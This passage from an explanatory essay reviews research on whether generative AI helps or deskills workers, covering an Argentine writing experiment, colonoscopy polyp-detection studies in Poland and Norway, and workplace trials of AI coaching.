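*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,174 adults in Argentina on an invented work problem. Participants got an email from a boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that explained what was wrong and how to fix it. Those with an AI wrote much better replies, with a gain of 1.24 SD for people with less education and 0.83 SD for people with more.

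Everyone then answered questions without the AI, including one about the cause of the problem. People who had used it did no worse than the others. Those with less education did slightly better (by 0.17 SD), so they kept about a seventh of their original gain. People who had relied heavily on the AI did much better if they had also worked hard on the task themselves.

The questions were about the same problem, so they tested whether people had understood the answer, not whether they could solve a new problem. Participants also knew that their pay depended partly on these questions, which, as at Middlebury College, gave them a reason to understand what the AI had written. Employees who only have to send the email may not try to understand it.

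### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel for growths called polyps. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

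The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, the harm is serious, because missed adenomas can become cancers.

But there was no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that a change in patients, the season or a longer-term trend could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

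A newer study in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish study's.

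| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | Later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the AI. Their rate also looked higher afterward than at the start, but three doctors with below-average rates did only 56 of the 476 later colonoscopies. That gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Neither group's rate changed significantly from before the AI to after it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a sizable loss. The study also had no comparison group.

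Even if the Polish result is right, it is weak evidence about coaching. The AI marks a spot on an image but doesn't explain anything, ask questions or respond to a doctor's reasoning, and no group had a version that did. Doctors might do worse without it because they have become used to waiting for the mark, a problem of attention that may have little to do with understanding. The study is relevant to whether people lose skills when a tool does part of their work, but not to whether hints would have protected those skills.

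### The missing workplace trial

The closest experiment from 2026 changed how employees worked with an AI, but did not compare coaching with direct answers. Farach, Cambon and colleagues, in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), studied 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. Pairs who followed a set procedure for using it together wrote worse documents than pairs who used it however they liked.

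The researchers measured the quality of the documents, the employees' experience and their beliefs about AI. They did not test what the employees could do alone, so the procedure might have taught them something the experiment didn't detect. But lower quality still matters when a company needs the document, and a coaching tool could lower quality too.

*Prompt Coach* (2026) tested a coach at work. The coach asked 15 professional developers guiding questions about how to write requests for code, and their requests improved after an hour. But all the developers came from one organization, and none got direct answers for comparison.

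*AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, may provide better evidence about learning. A large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support staff a set of AI tools, and the outcomes include later learning. But the trial compares having the tools with not having them, so it won't show whether coaching works better than direct answers.

### Which school findings carry over

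The finding most likely to apply to adults at work is that people learn less when an answer replaces useful practice. Studies found this in school mathematics and among working developers. It matters most for trainees, who may later have to check work they never learned to do. Experienced employees who hand over familiar tasks risk less, at least in the short run.

Finished answers can probably teach adults too, if they show the method and people have a reason to study them. The support agents are the best example. Employers can't assume the same for junior staff, though, because the junior patent lawyers showed no measurable gain.

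The loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues found matters mainly when people have to work without the AI. Most employees will continue to have the AI, and they can't simply skip their work. The result may therefore be relevant to an outage, but it is a poor guide to an ordinary working day. The Sydney students' poor memory of their own code also matters less at work, unless someone later has to explain or repair that code without the AI.

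Employees will probably also make little use of coaching tools, perhaps even less than students did. Students in the coaching trials usually had time set aside for practice, while employees with a deadline have to find that time themselves, and most can get a direct answer from another chatbot. A company that wants its staff to learn from an AI coach may therefore have to give them time for coaching and reserve it for tasks they will need to understand.
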